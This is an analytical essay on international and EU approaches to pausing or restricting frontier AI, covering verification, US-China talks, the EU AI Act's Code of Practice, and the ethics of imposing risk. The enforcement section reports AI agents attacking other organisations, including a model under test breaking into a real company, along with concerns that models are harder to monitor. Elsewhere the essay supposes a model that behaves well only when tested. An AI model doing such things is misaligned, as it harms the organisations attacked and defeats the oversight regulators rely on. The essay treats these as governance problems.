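Carlsmith lists several techniques from Aguirre. Chips could report their location, connect only to approved chips, or run under a speed limit. With attested training, chips would produce a record of the training they had done, which inspectors could check. Some of this is possible with existing hardware, but no government has relied on it to police a rival that has physical control of the chips and a strong incentive to tamper with them.

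Amodei considers embedding evaluators in AI companies the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. These evaluators could see much more than visiting inspectors, but only if the company, and in China the state, let them in. Governments would also need many more experts. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget of the American government's AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's.

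#### Detect secret training

Satellites and electricity records can reveal a very large undeclared data centre, but a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need only about 14 megawatts, which a large factory could plausibly use. Intelligence agencies would therefore probably depend on informants, intercepted messages and purchase records to find it.

Better algorithms make small secret projects more dangerous over time. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a range of five to 14. If the leading countries pause, a secret project with one tenth of their compute needs log2(10), or about 3.3, halvings to catch up. The table shows how long this would take at the central estimate and at both ends of the range.

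| Secret project's share of the leader's compute | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 1% | 2.8 years | 4.4 years | 7.8 years |

Algorithmic progress would probably slow during a pause because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but AI systems that do research could speed it up. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of maintaining a pause for at least a few years, and possibly a fair amount longer, but that algorithmic progress could make a pause lasting decades unworkable.

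Stopping algorithmic research would require governments to watch what scientists do on ordinary computers worldwide. Carlsmith finds surveillance on that scale much scarier than chip controls.

#### Respond to breaches

A state that wanted to leave the pause could expel the inspectors and start training. The other states could cut off its chip supply, though this would work less well against a country that made its own. They could also impose sanctions or, as a last resort, hack or bomb its data centres.

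All of this is technically possible now, and the last resort risks a war between nuclear powers. Carlsmith suggests that the parties might deliberately build approved data centres in places vulnerable to attack, so that everyone would know a breach would fail. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) propose relying on the threat of sabotage alone to deter states from racing. Carlsmith calls this dangerously unstable, since states could learn to defend against the sabotage.

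#### Decide when to resume

A treaty differs most from domestic regulation in how development resumes. A national regulator can read a company's secret methods in a safety case and keep them from competitors. An international body would employ people from rival states, and the United States would assume that anything it submitted would reach Beijing. Any leaked methods would speed up secret projects and so shorten the pause for everyone.

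The parties could share everything, but the leading country would give up its algorithmic advantage. They could leave out approvals, but the pause would then have no orderly end. Carlsmith also mentions AI-assisted evaluation and more neutral assessors, but neither exists in a form that both governments would trust.

The parties would also have to agree on a standard for resuming. Carlsmith warns against setting it too high, because a pause has downsides too. He puts the risk of a non-AI existential catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or nuclear war, at roughly 0.1% a year, and assumes for simplicity that safe superintelligence would end it. Each year of delay then has to cut the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. He thinks the first years of a pause would do this easily, but once the risk from AI had fallen to 0.1%, another year could not. If people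 also count the roughly 0.75% of the world's population that dies each year, some of whom superintelligence might have saved, the pause should end much sooner.

On these assumptions, a treaty that required the risk to fall to 1 in 10,000 would last too long. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would remove the other dangers, and Carlsmith doubts that it would do so quickly.

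### Nuclear precedents

Proposals for an AI treaty often start from the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. Under the treaty, five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons, and other members renounce them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. IAEA inspectors check that members do not divert uranium or plutonium to weapons.

The nuclear non-proliferation system has worked better than many people expected in the 1960s, when governments feared that dozens of countries would soon have nuclear weapons, but it has clear gaps. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later. Inspectors missed much of Iraq's secret programme until after the 1991 Gulf War.

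Chips are a reasonable counterpart to enriched uranium because both are scarce, physical and hard to make, unlike algorithms and model weights, which a thief can copy in minutes. An IAEA inspector can weigh plutonium without learning how to design a warhead, but someone assessing an AI safety case may have to learn how the model works.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restrains countries that don't yet have the weapons. An AI pause would have to restrain the countries in the lead, which makes it more like the arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei compares his proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement to the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles and calls it just at the edge of what is possible. Each side could count the other's missile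 silos by satellite, but AI research is much easier to hide. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and then ran a vast secret biological weapons programme for nearly 20 years.

### How long a pause could last without China

If the United States and its allies paused while China continued at its present speed, Chinese developers would catch up in six to 12 months, by Amodei's figures. To keep a three-month lead, the United States and its allies would have to end the pause after three to nine months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, which is within his range.

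Open-weight models may follow the best models more closely. Epoch estimated in October 2025 that they lagged by about three months on average. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a treaty that included China would address much of this problem, but it could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

Catching up is easier than leading because Chinese developers can learn from published American work and from the outputs of American models. A pause would end the supply of both. thezvi thinks America's lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially when measured by how far China would push the frontier by itself. A pause by America alone might therefore be safe for somewhat longer than a year, but that is still less time than Greenblatt and Clymer expect the science to need. If China joined the treaty, the figures for small secret projects suggest a safe pause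 of two to four years, which is more than Amodei hopes to gain.

### What a joint pause could make worse

Carlsmith worries mainly that an international regime would concentrate power. Governments could merge frontier development into a single project, or one country could use military dominance to impose the rules on others. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, has a similar objection to Amodei's domestic plan. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never discusses aligning the officials who would control the kill switch.

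A pause could also let authoritarian states catch up while democracies kept their promises. Carlsmith criticises AI safety advocates for often dismissing this risk, though he notes that a pause also gives societies time to protect their checks and balances. Sunset clauses and several independent oversight bodies would reduce the danger of abuse, but would also make the response to cheating slower and weaker.

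### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

#### Washington and Beijing

The 2024 talks in Switzerland failed partly because the Chinese delegation wanted to discuss export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". In November 2024 the two governments nevertheless agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

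Anthropic's Mythos model revived the US-China talks in May 2026. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular discussions and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements in which both governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits. Neither statement mentions a limit on development.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. He was speaking ahead of a meeting between their leaders planned for Shenzhen in mid-November. Such an exchange would be useful groundwork for a treaty, since states must agree on how to test a model before they can agree on when to approve it.

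The incident channel needs more work. Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share with each other. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the US-China relationship allows.

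Neither the United States nor China wants a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered Amodei's September essay with "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to curb China's development and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei's plan gives Chinese officials some reason to be suspicious, because it combines safety talks with tighter export controls.

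A crisis could change both governments' minds. *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a scenario in which an emergency meeting with the president leads to a deal with China. It predicts no multi-year process to build expertise beforehand, so officials would have to use whatever verification tools already existed. This is a good reason to develop the tools now, as the Institute for Progress recommends doing through the bilateral dialogue.

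#### Britain's compact and the EU

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of the largest economies, this month. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants its members to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists its four aims:

- People stay in control of AI systems and can intervene.
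- Developers disclose risks and report incidents.
- Independent experts assess how well companies manage the risks.
- The public benefits, including through science and medicine.

Burnham's proposals do not include a pause, but the evidence he cites would support a stronger measure. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

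Britain is also putting the international agreement ahead of a domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the compact fails, Britain could end up with neither an agreement nor a law. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, summarising a Politico report, says the compact would need American and Chinese approval and few people know what form it will take. It adds that Burnham will probably avoid any substantive move when he takes over from Trump in Miami. Trump has dismissed international guardrails.

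In September, Finland and Norway led 22 countries in a declaration on frontier AI safety that proposed global oversight. Neither the United States nor Britain signed. According to mitk.am's *Թրամփի պատճառով Բերնհեմի՝ արհեստական բանականության (ԱԲ) ոլորտին առնչվող ծրագրերն արդեն իսկ խաթարվել* (2026), a person familiar with the British government's thinking said it feared that signing formal agreements at this stage would alienate the White House. The White House had told OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's institute until American testers had cleared them.

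The European Union's priority is its own AI Act, and it has not made a joint pause its policy. The Act binds foreign companies that sell in Europe but doesn't commit other governments to anything. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who has represented Britain in UN work on AI, worries that the EU, France and Canada would happily replace Britain as a leader on the issue. A European coalition could set standards for its own market but could not pause frontier development, which happens mostly in the United States and China.

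#### Antitrust limits

AI companies could in theory slow down together without waiting for governments. The New York State Assembly (2026) published a statement in September calling on all frontier laboratories to negotiate a shared pacing framework that third parties could verify. Anthropic had earlier proposed a mechanism for leading laboratories to slow or pause frontier training, though it came with strict limitations, according to an analysis from Fudan University.

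American antitrust law is an obstacle to a coordinated pause. Competitors generally may not agree to restrict what they produce, and a pact to postpone the next generation of models could look like such an agreement. Each company can delay a model on its own, as Anthropic has done for six weeks, but it takes a legal risk if it first gets its rivals to promise to do the same. Infobae reports that Amodei's plan for coordination among companies in democratic countries would need an antitrust waiver from the US government.

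A promise by the Justice Department not to prosecute companies under antitrust law would leave customers and investors free to sue. An antitrust exemption passed by Congress would be safer. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence when they cooperate under a government-approved voluntary agreement, but nobody has tested whether it would cover a slowdown in AI. A law or treaty that set the same limit for everyone would avoid the antitrust problem, since the companies would not be making an agreement among themselves.

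#### The chance of a treaty

A binding pause that includes both the United States and China is very unlikely before 2029. It would require Trump to reverse his position and Xi to trust an American proposal. A formal treaty would also need approval from two thirds of the Senate. A president could sign an executive agreement without the Senate, but the next president could abandon it, and Beijing would know that. Shared testing methods and a working incident channel are much more likely, and both would make a later pause easier to verify.

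### The example application under a joint pause

Under a conditional halt, an international body refuses permission to run a new model if the developer can justify only a risk estimate of "below 1 in 100". A domestic regulator would do the same, but the international body would also refuse a Chinese developer with the same evidence, so the first company doesn't lose the market to a rival. The company can keep selling its older models, and inspectors make sure that the new one stays switched off. To reapply, the company has to let assessors from rival states see evidence that may reveal how it built the model, and its own government might forbid this.

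If countries agree to slow development, a developer waits and submits to outside checks, then probably proceeds even though nobody has shown that the risk is below 1 in 100. Under an indefinite halt, it cannot apply for permission to proceed.

No agreement on a coordinated international pause exists as of December 2026. A government that refuses this developer therefore does so alone, and a Chinese company may have a comparable model within 6 to 12 months.

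## What the EU AI Act does when systemic risk cannot be shown acceptable

Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power under the AI Act to order a frontier model off the European market, wherever its developer is based. But the Act sets no numerical limit on risk, and the developer makes the first judgement about whether the risk is acceptable.

### Which models the Act covers

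Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. Every provider of a general-purpose model has duties, such as documenting the model and having a copyright policy, and providers of models with systemic risk have more. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. The full definition, in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, covers harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

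According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model can be classified as posing systemic risk if it matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that it does if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that the provider can then argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and that the Commission can change the criteria as the technology advances.

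### What Article 55 asks for

Article 55 gives providers of these models four duties:

- Test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
- Assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using it.
- Keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay.
- Protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack.

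None of the four obligations in Article 55 sets a maximum level of risk. A provider that cut a yearly risk of catastrophe from 1 in 10 to 1 in 50 would have mitigated it, though few people would call the result safe. Article 55 also has no rule for a provider that can't estimate the risk. The idea that a risk must be acceptable before a provider goes ahead comes from a separate document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

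### How the Code decides whether a risk is acceptable

Independent experts drafted the Code, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Commission describes it as a voluntary tool that gives providers one way to show that they comply with the Act. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Of the Code's three chapters, only the one on safety and security concerns systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces that chapter's text.

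Under this chapter a provider has to consider four risks for every model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and large-scale harmful manipulation of people. It also looks for other risks. For each risk it works out how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a percentage or a word such as "moderate", so a provider can complete the procedure without giving a numerical probability.

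#### Tiers and safety margins

Each provider writes its own acceptance criteria in its Safety and Security Framework. For the four listed risks, the criteria must include tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. A provider may add risk estimates to a tier. The provider outlines the safeguards each tier requires and justifies its claim that models meeting the criteria are acceptably safe. It also forecasts when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached.

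The provider then has to apply the criteria with a safety margin. The margin should allow for abilities that testers failed to draw out, improvements after the tests, and safeguards that people get around or switch off.

Suppose a provider's next tier for hacking begins when a model completes 50% of a set of expert tasks, and its new model completes 38%. Better methods later raised earlier models' scores by 8 percentage points, and the provider expects new tools to add 5 more within six months. If it uses a margin of 13 points, it should treat the model as scoring 51% and apply the next tier's safeguards, but with a margin of 10 points the score would be 48% and it could leave its safeguards as they are. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but gives no method for setting it.

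That freedom matters most where evidence is weakest. If a provider can't rule out that its model behaves well only in tests, its safety margin should arguably allow for the possibility that all its tests are misleading. No powerful model would pass with a margin that wide.

#### What happens if the risk is not acceptable

A signatory promises to continue developing, selling or using a model only if its systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable". If they are not, or soon won't be, the provider has to bring the risk down before going on. It must do three things:

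1. Hold the model back from the market, restrict access to it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary.
2. Add safeguards or better security.
3. Identify, analyse and judge the risks again.

The Code does not limit the number of assessment rounds. If the provider never judges the risk acceptable, the model does not advance to the next stage, which for that provider is a de facto moratorium.

This wording puts the burden of proof on the provider, so a model fails the test if nobody can estimate its risk, just as it would if it had proved dangerous. The chapter's introduction supports this reading, since signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle where scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment. On paper, the Code contains an affirmative safety requirement, but each provider applies it to itself, against its own criteria.

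#### The report to the regulator

The provider explains its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It must give a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The provider must update the report when something seriously undermines the justification, and generally at least every six months for its most capable models.

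The AI Office doesn't approve the report before release. The provider has to submit it by the day the model goes on sale, but can submit the full version up to 15 business days later if it supplies a shorter one first and the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith. So customers may be using a model before any official has read the full report.

### The easier route for similar models

A provider can skip some of this work if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It then doesn't need outside evaluators for the risk in question. If the model qualifies on every risk, the provider is also free of the six-monthly updates. The new model has to meet three conditions:

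- The provider foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- The provider knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

A reference model must either have gone through the full procedure or have been on the market before the Code was published. A model that predates the Code qualifies without anyone having shown that its risk is acceptable, unless there are reasonable grounds to believe it is not. Claude Opus 4 predates the Code, but whether Anthropic could use it as a reference for biological weapons risk depends on whether its evaluators' finding about that risk counts as reasonable grounds.

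The route is much stricter than the marginal-risk argument that developers make about their rivals. A provider needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, which usually means using one of its own, so it can't point to a competitor's closed model. And because a newer reference model must have completed the full procedure, a provider can't justify a long series of slightly stronger models just by comparing each one with the last.

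The chapter's security rules are looser. Under the Code, a provider doesn't have to protect a model against theft if anyone can already download a more capable one. This makes sense because a thief would have little reason to steal the weaker model, but it also means that when one company publishes the weights of a strong model, it lowers the security duties of every company whose models are less capable.

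### How rarely providers define acceptable risk

Because the Code lets providers set the criteria, its strength depends on the criteria they choose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The study was done for SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

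Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found at any of the 12 on every criterion:

| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The lowest figure in the right-hand column is for analysing and evaluating risks, which includes deciding how much risk to tolerate. No company reached 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Most described their limits with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" and gave no measurable conditions. A company's choice of safeguards implies a tolerance even if the company never states one, but outsiders can't see that tolerance or notice when it rises.

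Many companies also promised only that they "may consider" steps such as pausing, or would take them "as appropriate". Several compared their risk with their competitors', as in the marginal-risk argument. For loss of control, companies mostly described open research questions instead of safeguards.

These scores need some caution because SaferAI designed both the underlying standard and the scoring, and a low score may reflect a young field more than a careless company. Stelling and colleagues assessed written promises in public documents, and a company's practice can be better or worse than its promises. The AI Office may also know more, since signatories send it unredacted frameworks. Even so, the companies could have published a limit, and hardly any came close to doing so. If the confidential versions are similar, the AI Office is checking decisions against criteria that almost any decision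 could satisfy.

The Code is more specific about who should decide. A signatory meets one of its governance measures if, among other things, it makes an executive who doesn't run research or products responsible for monitoring risk. The median score on a similar criterion in the SaferAI assessment was 0%. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers providers a detailed checklist for the Code's measure.

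### What the Commission can do

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. They form a ladder:

| Article | Power | When the Commission can use it |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Ask for documents and information | To check whether a provider complies |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, with access that can extend to source code | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk |
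| 93 | Require safeguards, or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | When necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Fine the provider | For an intentional or negligent breach, including false answers or refused access |

The highest fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. A fine that large would matter to a frontier developer, but losing the European market could cost it far more.

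Before using its strongest powers, the Commission can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. A cautious regulator would probably prefer this to a contested order.

#### The burden of proof moves

The Commission needs more evidence to impose safeguards than the Code requires before a provider must stop. Under Article 93, it can require safeguards against a systemic risk if its own evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". Its advisory panel of independent scientists can issue a formal alert about a "concrete identifiable risk". Both standards require some positive sign of danger.

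Under the Code, a provider must stop when nobody can estimate its model's risk. If it goes ahead anyway, the Commission may lack the evidence to force safeguards on it. Article 93 doesn't repeat the evaluation condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, so the Commission could argue that it may withdraw one on weaker evidence. That would be strange, since withdrawal is harsher than requiring safeguards, and the provider would challenge it in the EU's Court of Justice.

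A safer course for the Commission would be to challenge the provider's reasoning. If a Model Report doesn't justify its conclusion, the Commission could fine the provider for failing to assess and mitigate the risk as Article 55 requires. It would only have to show that the assessment was inadequate, which is much easier than showing that the model is dangerous.

### Providers that did not sign

Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 binds every provider of a model with systemic risk. *Article 55* requires a provider that neither follows an approved code nor meets a European harmonised standard to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

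A company that has not signed the Code has not promised to stop when it can't determine that a risk is acceptable. It could argue that by assessing the risk and adding reasonable safeguards, it has done everything Article 55 mentions. The Commission could answer that adequate means of compliance must be about as protective as the Code. Its guidelines give this reading some support by suggesting that non-signatories compare their own measures with the Code's. However, the Commission acknowledges that its guidelines are not legally binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

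Even a signatory that breaks the Code has not necessarily broken the law, because it could try to show that it complied with the law in some other way. The strictest rule in the system, which bars signatories from proceeding without a favourable judgement, is therefore one of the least certain to hold up in court.

### The example application in Europe

The EU AI Act doesn't require a developer to apply for permission, even if it can defend only a risk estimate of "below 1 in 100". The developer notifies the Commission, writes its framework, gives outside evaluators time with the model (the Code considers 20 business days appropriate for most tests) and decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable.

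The next step depends on the criteria the developer wrote. Suppose company A adopted the limit from the invented rule, a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000. Its evidence falls short, so it has to hold the model back or restrict it, add safeguards and assess it again. Restricting the model to 1% of its planned customers would still leave a risk of about 1 in 480 on the earlier assumptions, so company A could not release it even to that group.

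Company B has the same model and the same evidence, but its framework allows release of a third-tier model once it has the safeguards for that tier. Company B installs them, rates the remaining risk "moderate" and finds it acceptable. Its report doesn't have to include the 1 in 100 figure. Company B sells its model and company A doesn't, even though company A wrote the more honest criteria.

The AI Office could object that company B's criteria are not appropriate, since the Code requires the company to justify them. It would start by asking questions, then might test the model itself. Its tests would probably be as inconclusive as company B's. Company B could keep selling the model in the meantime, unless it agreed to stop or the Commission ordered it to.

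### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests within weeks of getting its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

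The focus then shifted to the summer's break-ins. The article *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about their agents' attacks on other organisations, and that the AI Office found the documents insufficient. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, as saying that the companies had reported incidents but the Commission had learned of some from the press. She also said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and that formal investigations were possible.

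According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the November questions also covered reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. This bears directly on a developer's claim that its risk is acceptable, because most safeguards against loss of control depend on people seeing what a model does. By late November the Commission was still gathering information and had not announced any fine or any order to restrict a model under these rules.

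#### Whether the Act reaches testing

The biggest legal dispute is about models that are not yet on sale. The IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led negotiations on the Act, say this leaves Europeans unprotected. A Commission spokesman replied that the law applies "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

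The Commission has a reasonable case when a model under test breaks into a real company, because the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions and Article 55 mentions risks that stem from development. Its case is much weaker for a model that a company uses only internally. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble says the duties should not apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Company A could probably keep using its unreleased model to design the next one, unless it kept the Code's promise, which covers use as well as sale.

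#### Staff and access

Few people are available to judge these cases. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and the whole AI Office has about 125. The chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 staff in the AI safety unit alone. They also assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years.

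The office also doesn't fully control its access to the models it needs to test. The New Indian Express reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of American export control orders, and that an EU official admitted this could happen again.

#### What the omnibus changed

The 2026 amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, barely affect these duties. The amendments took effect on 27 July and postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 or August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and that the Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2026. A transition rule in the original Act matters more, because it gives providers until August 2027 to bring models already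 on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

### Which of the six answers it resembles

The Code's wording comes closest to refusing permission until a developer shows that its model is safe, but in practice the Act comes closest to allowing release with the risk disclosed. The developer decides when to release, using a standard it wrote, and the regulator reads its explanation at about the same time as customers get the model.

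Europe's version is considerably stronger than California's because the full explanation goes to an authority that can test the model and take it off the market. It also resembles provisional approval in that a provider must name the conditions that would undermine its case and report again every six months. But permission doesn't expire if the new report is no better than the old one. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several advocacy groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

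The Commission could move towards a real affirmative safety requirement without a new law by refusing to treat a framework as adequate unless its tiers rest on a stated level of acceptable risk. It would have to defend that reading in court and say who may set the level. The drafting chairs recommended reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years, which would put the first review in July 2027.

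## Who may accept the remaining risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place, and no safeguard brings it to zero. Whoever allows a very capable model into use accepts that risk on behalf of everyone the model could harm. The EU's Code and disclosure laws both leave this decision to developers, who under the Code apply criteria they wrote themselves. A refusal or a cap gives the decision to a national government, and a joint pause gives it to several governments.

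Company boards, national regulators, legislatures, international bodies and the public could each claim the right to accept the risk. Their claims depend on what makes it fair to put other people in danger and how much danger is too much.

### Why ordinary consent fails

A patient who understands the dangers of an operation can agree to it, and an AI company's customers can similarly accept its terms of service. But a pandemic that a model helped to start would also kill people who aren't customers, and they can't avoid the danger by refusing the product.

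Most of the people exposed to the risk live outside the country that decides. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), but only about 4% of the world's population. If Congress accepted the risk, some 96% of the people exposed would have had no vote, and children and future generations have no vote in any country.

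Consent also requires information about the risk. A surgeon can tell a patient how often an operation goes wrong, but the developer in the invented application can say only that its evidence supports a risk "below 1 in 100".

Some philosophers have relied on tacit consent, which is weaker than explicit consent. John Locke argued in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that anyone who travels on a country's roads tacitly consents to its laws. David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a man carried onto a ship while asleep doesn't consent to the captain's authority by staying, because he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Hume's objection is stronger for a worldwide danger, because nobody can move out of its reach.

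Requiring everyone's actual consent would be too strict, because any one person could then forbid driving, which endangers strangers every day. Some risks must therefore be permissible without the agreement of everyone they threaten.

### When imposing a risk is fair

Sven Ove Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, starts from a right not to be put at risk by others' actions. He thinks this right may be overridden only when the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Road traffic can meet this condition, because a pedestrian endangered by cars also benefits from ambulances and deliveries, and may drive a car herself.

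Frontier AI meets this condition much less well. A farmer without internet access shares the danger of a catastrophe but gets few of the benefits. Supporters of early release can reply that new medicines would eventually reach the farmer too. This reply would be stronger if companies or governments had committed to sharing the gains.

Another possibility is to pay people for the risk. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick considered allowing people to harm others as long as they compensated the victims, and objected that everyone would still live in fear. Liability can't help, because no one could be paid after an extinction. Paying beforehand could be very expensive. Suppose people would on average want $10,000 a year to accept a 1 in 100 yearly chance of death. Paying eight billion people would cost $80 trillion a year, roughly two thirds of world output. At the same rate,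 a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 would cost $800 billion a year, and one of 1 in a million would cost $8 billion.

Nozick also thought that a society sometimes owes compensation to people it stops from taking risks, such as a person with epilepsy who is forbidden to drive and so loses something important to ordinary life. He did not think it owed compensation to someone stopped from playing Russian roulette on strangers. An AI company could argue that it resembles the person with epilepsy, but patients who waited longer for a medicine because a regulator refused to approve a harmless model would have a better claim to compensation.

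Some risks may be too grave for anyone to accept on others' behalf. Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that nobody may stake the existence of humanity as a whole on the outcome of an action. If he is right, it doesn't matter which body decides, because even a large majority of people now alive has no right to gamble with everyone who might come later. But inaction may also be a gamble if, as in Carlsmith's calculation, advanced AI would end other existential dangers. Jonas's rule then forbids both choices, and someone still has to compare the risks.

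### How British regulators fix tolerable risk

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates dangers from work, has published the levels of risk it will tolerate. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) sorts risks to an individual into three bands:

| One person's yearly chance of death | How HSE treats it |
|---|---|
| Below about 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |
| Up to 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, or 1 in 1,000 for a worker | Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable |
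| Above those limits | Unacceptable, with rare exceptions |

HSE calls a risk "tolerable" when society is willing to live with it for the sake of certain benefits, in the confidence that somebody is controlling it properly. A risk can be tolerable even if not everyone would agree to it.

Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers chemical plants and similar sites, a company in the middle band must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the reduction in risk is worth. For example, a safeguard that halves a 1 in 100 yearly chance of an accident that kills a million people would save 5,000 lives a year on average. At £2 million per life, it is worth £10 billion a year, and the company has to install it unless it costs far more than that. An AI developer under such a rule could not stop improving its safeguards just because it had reached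 the legal limit.

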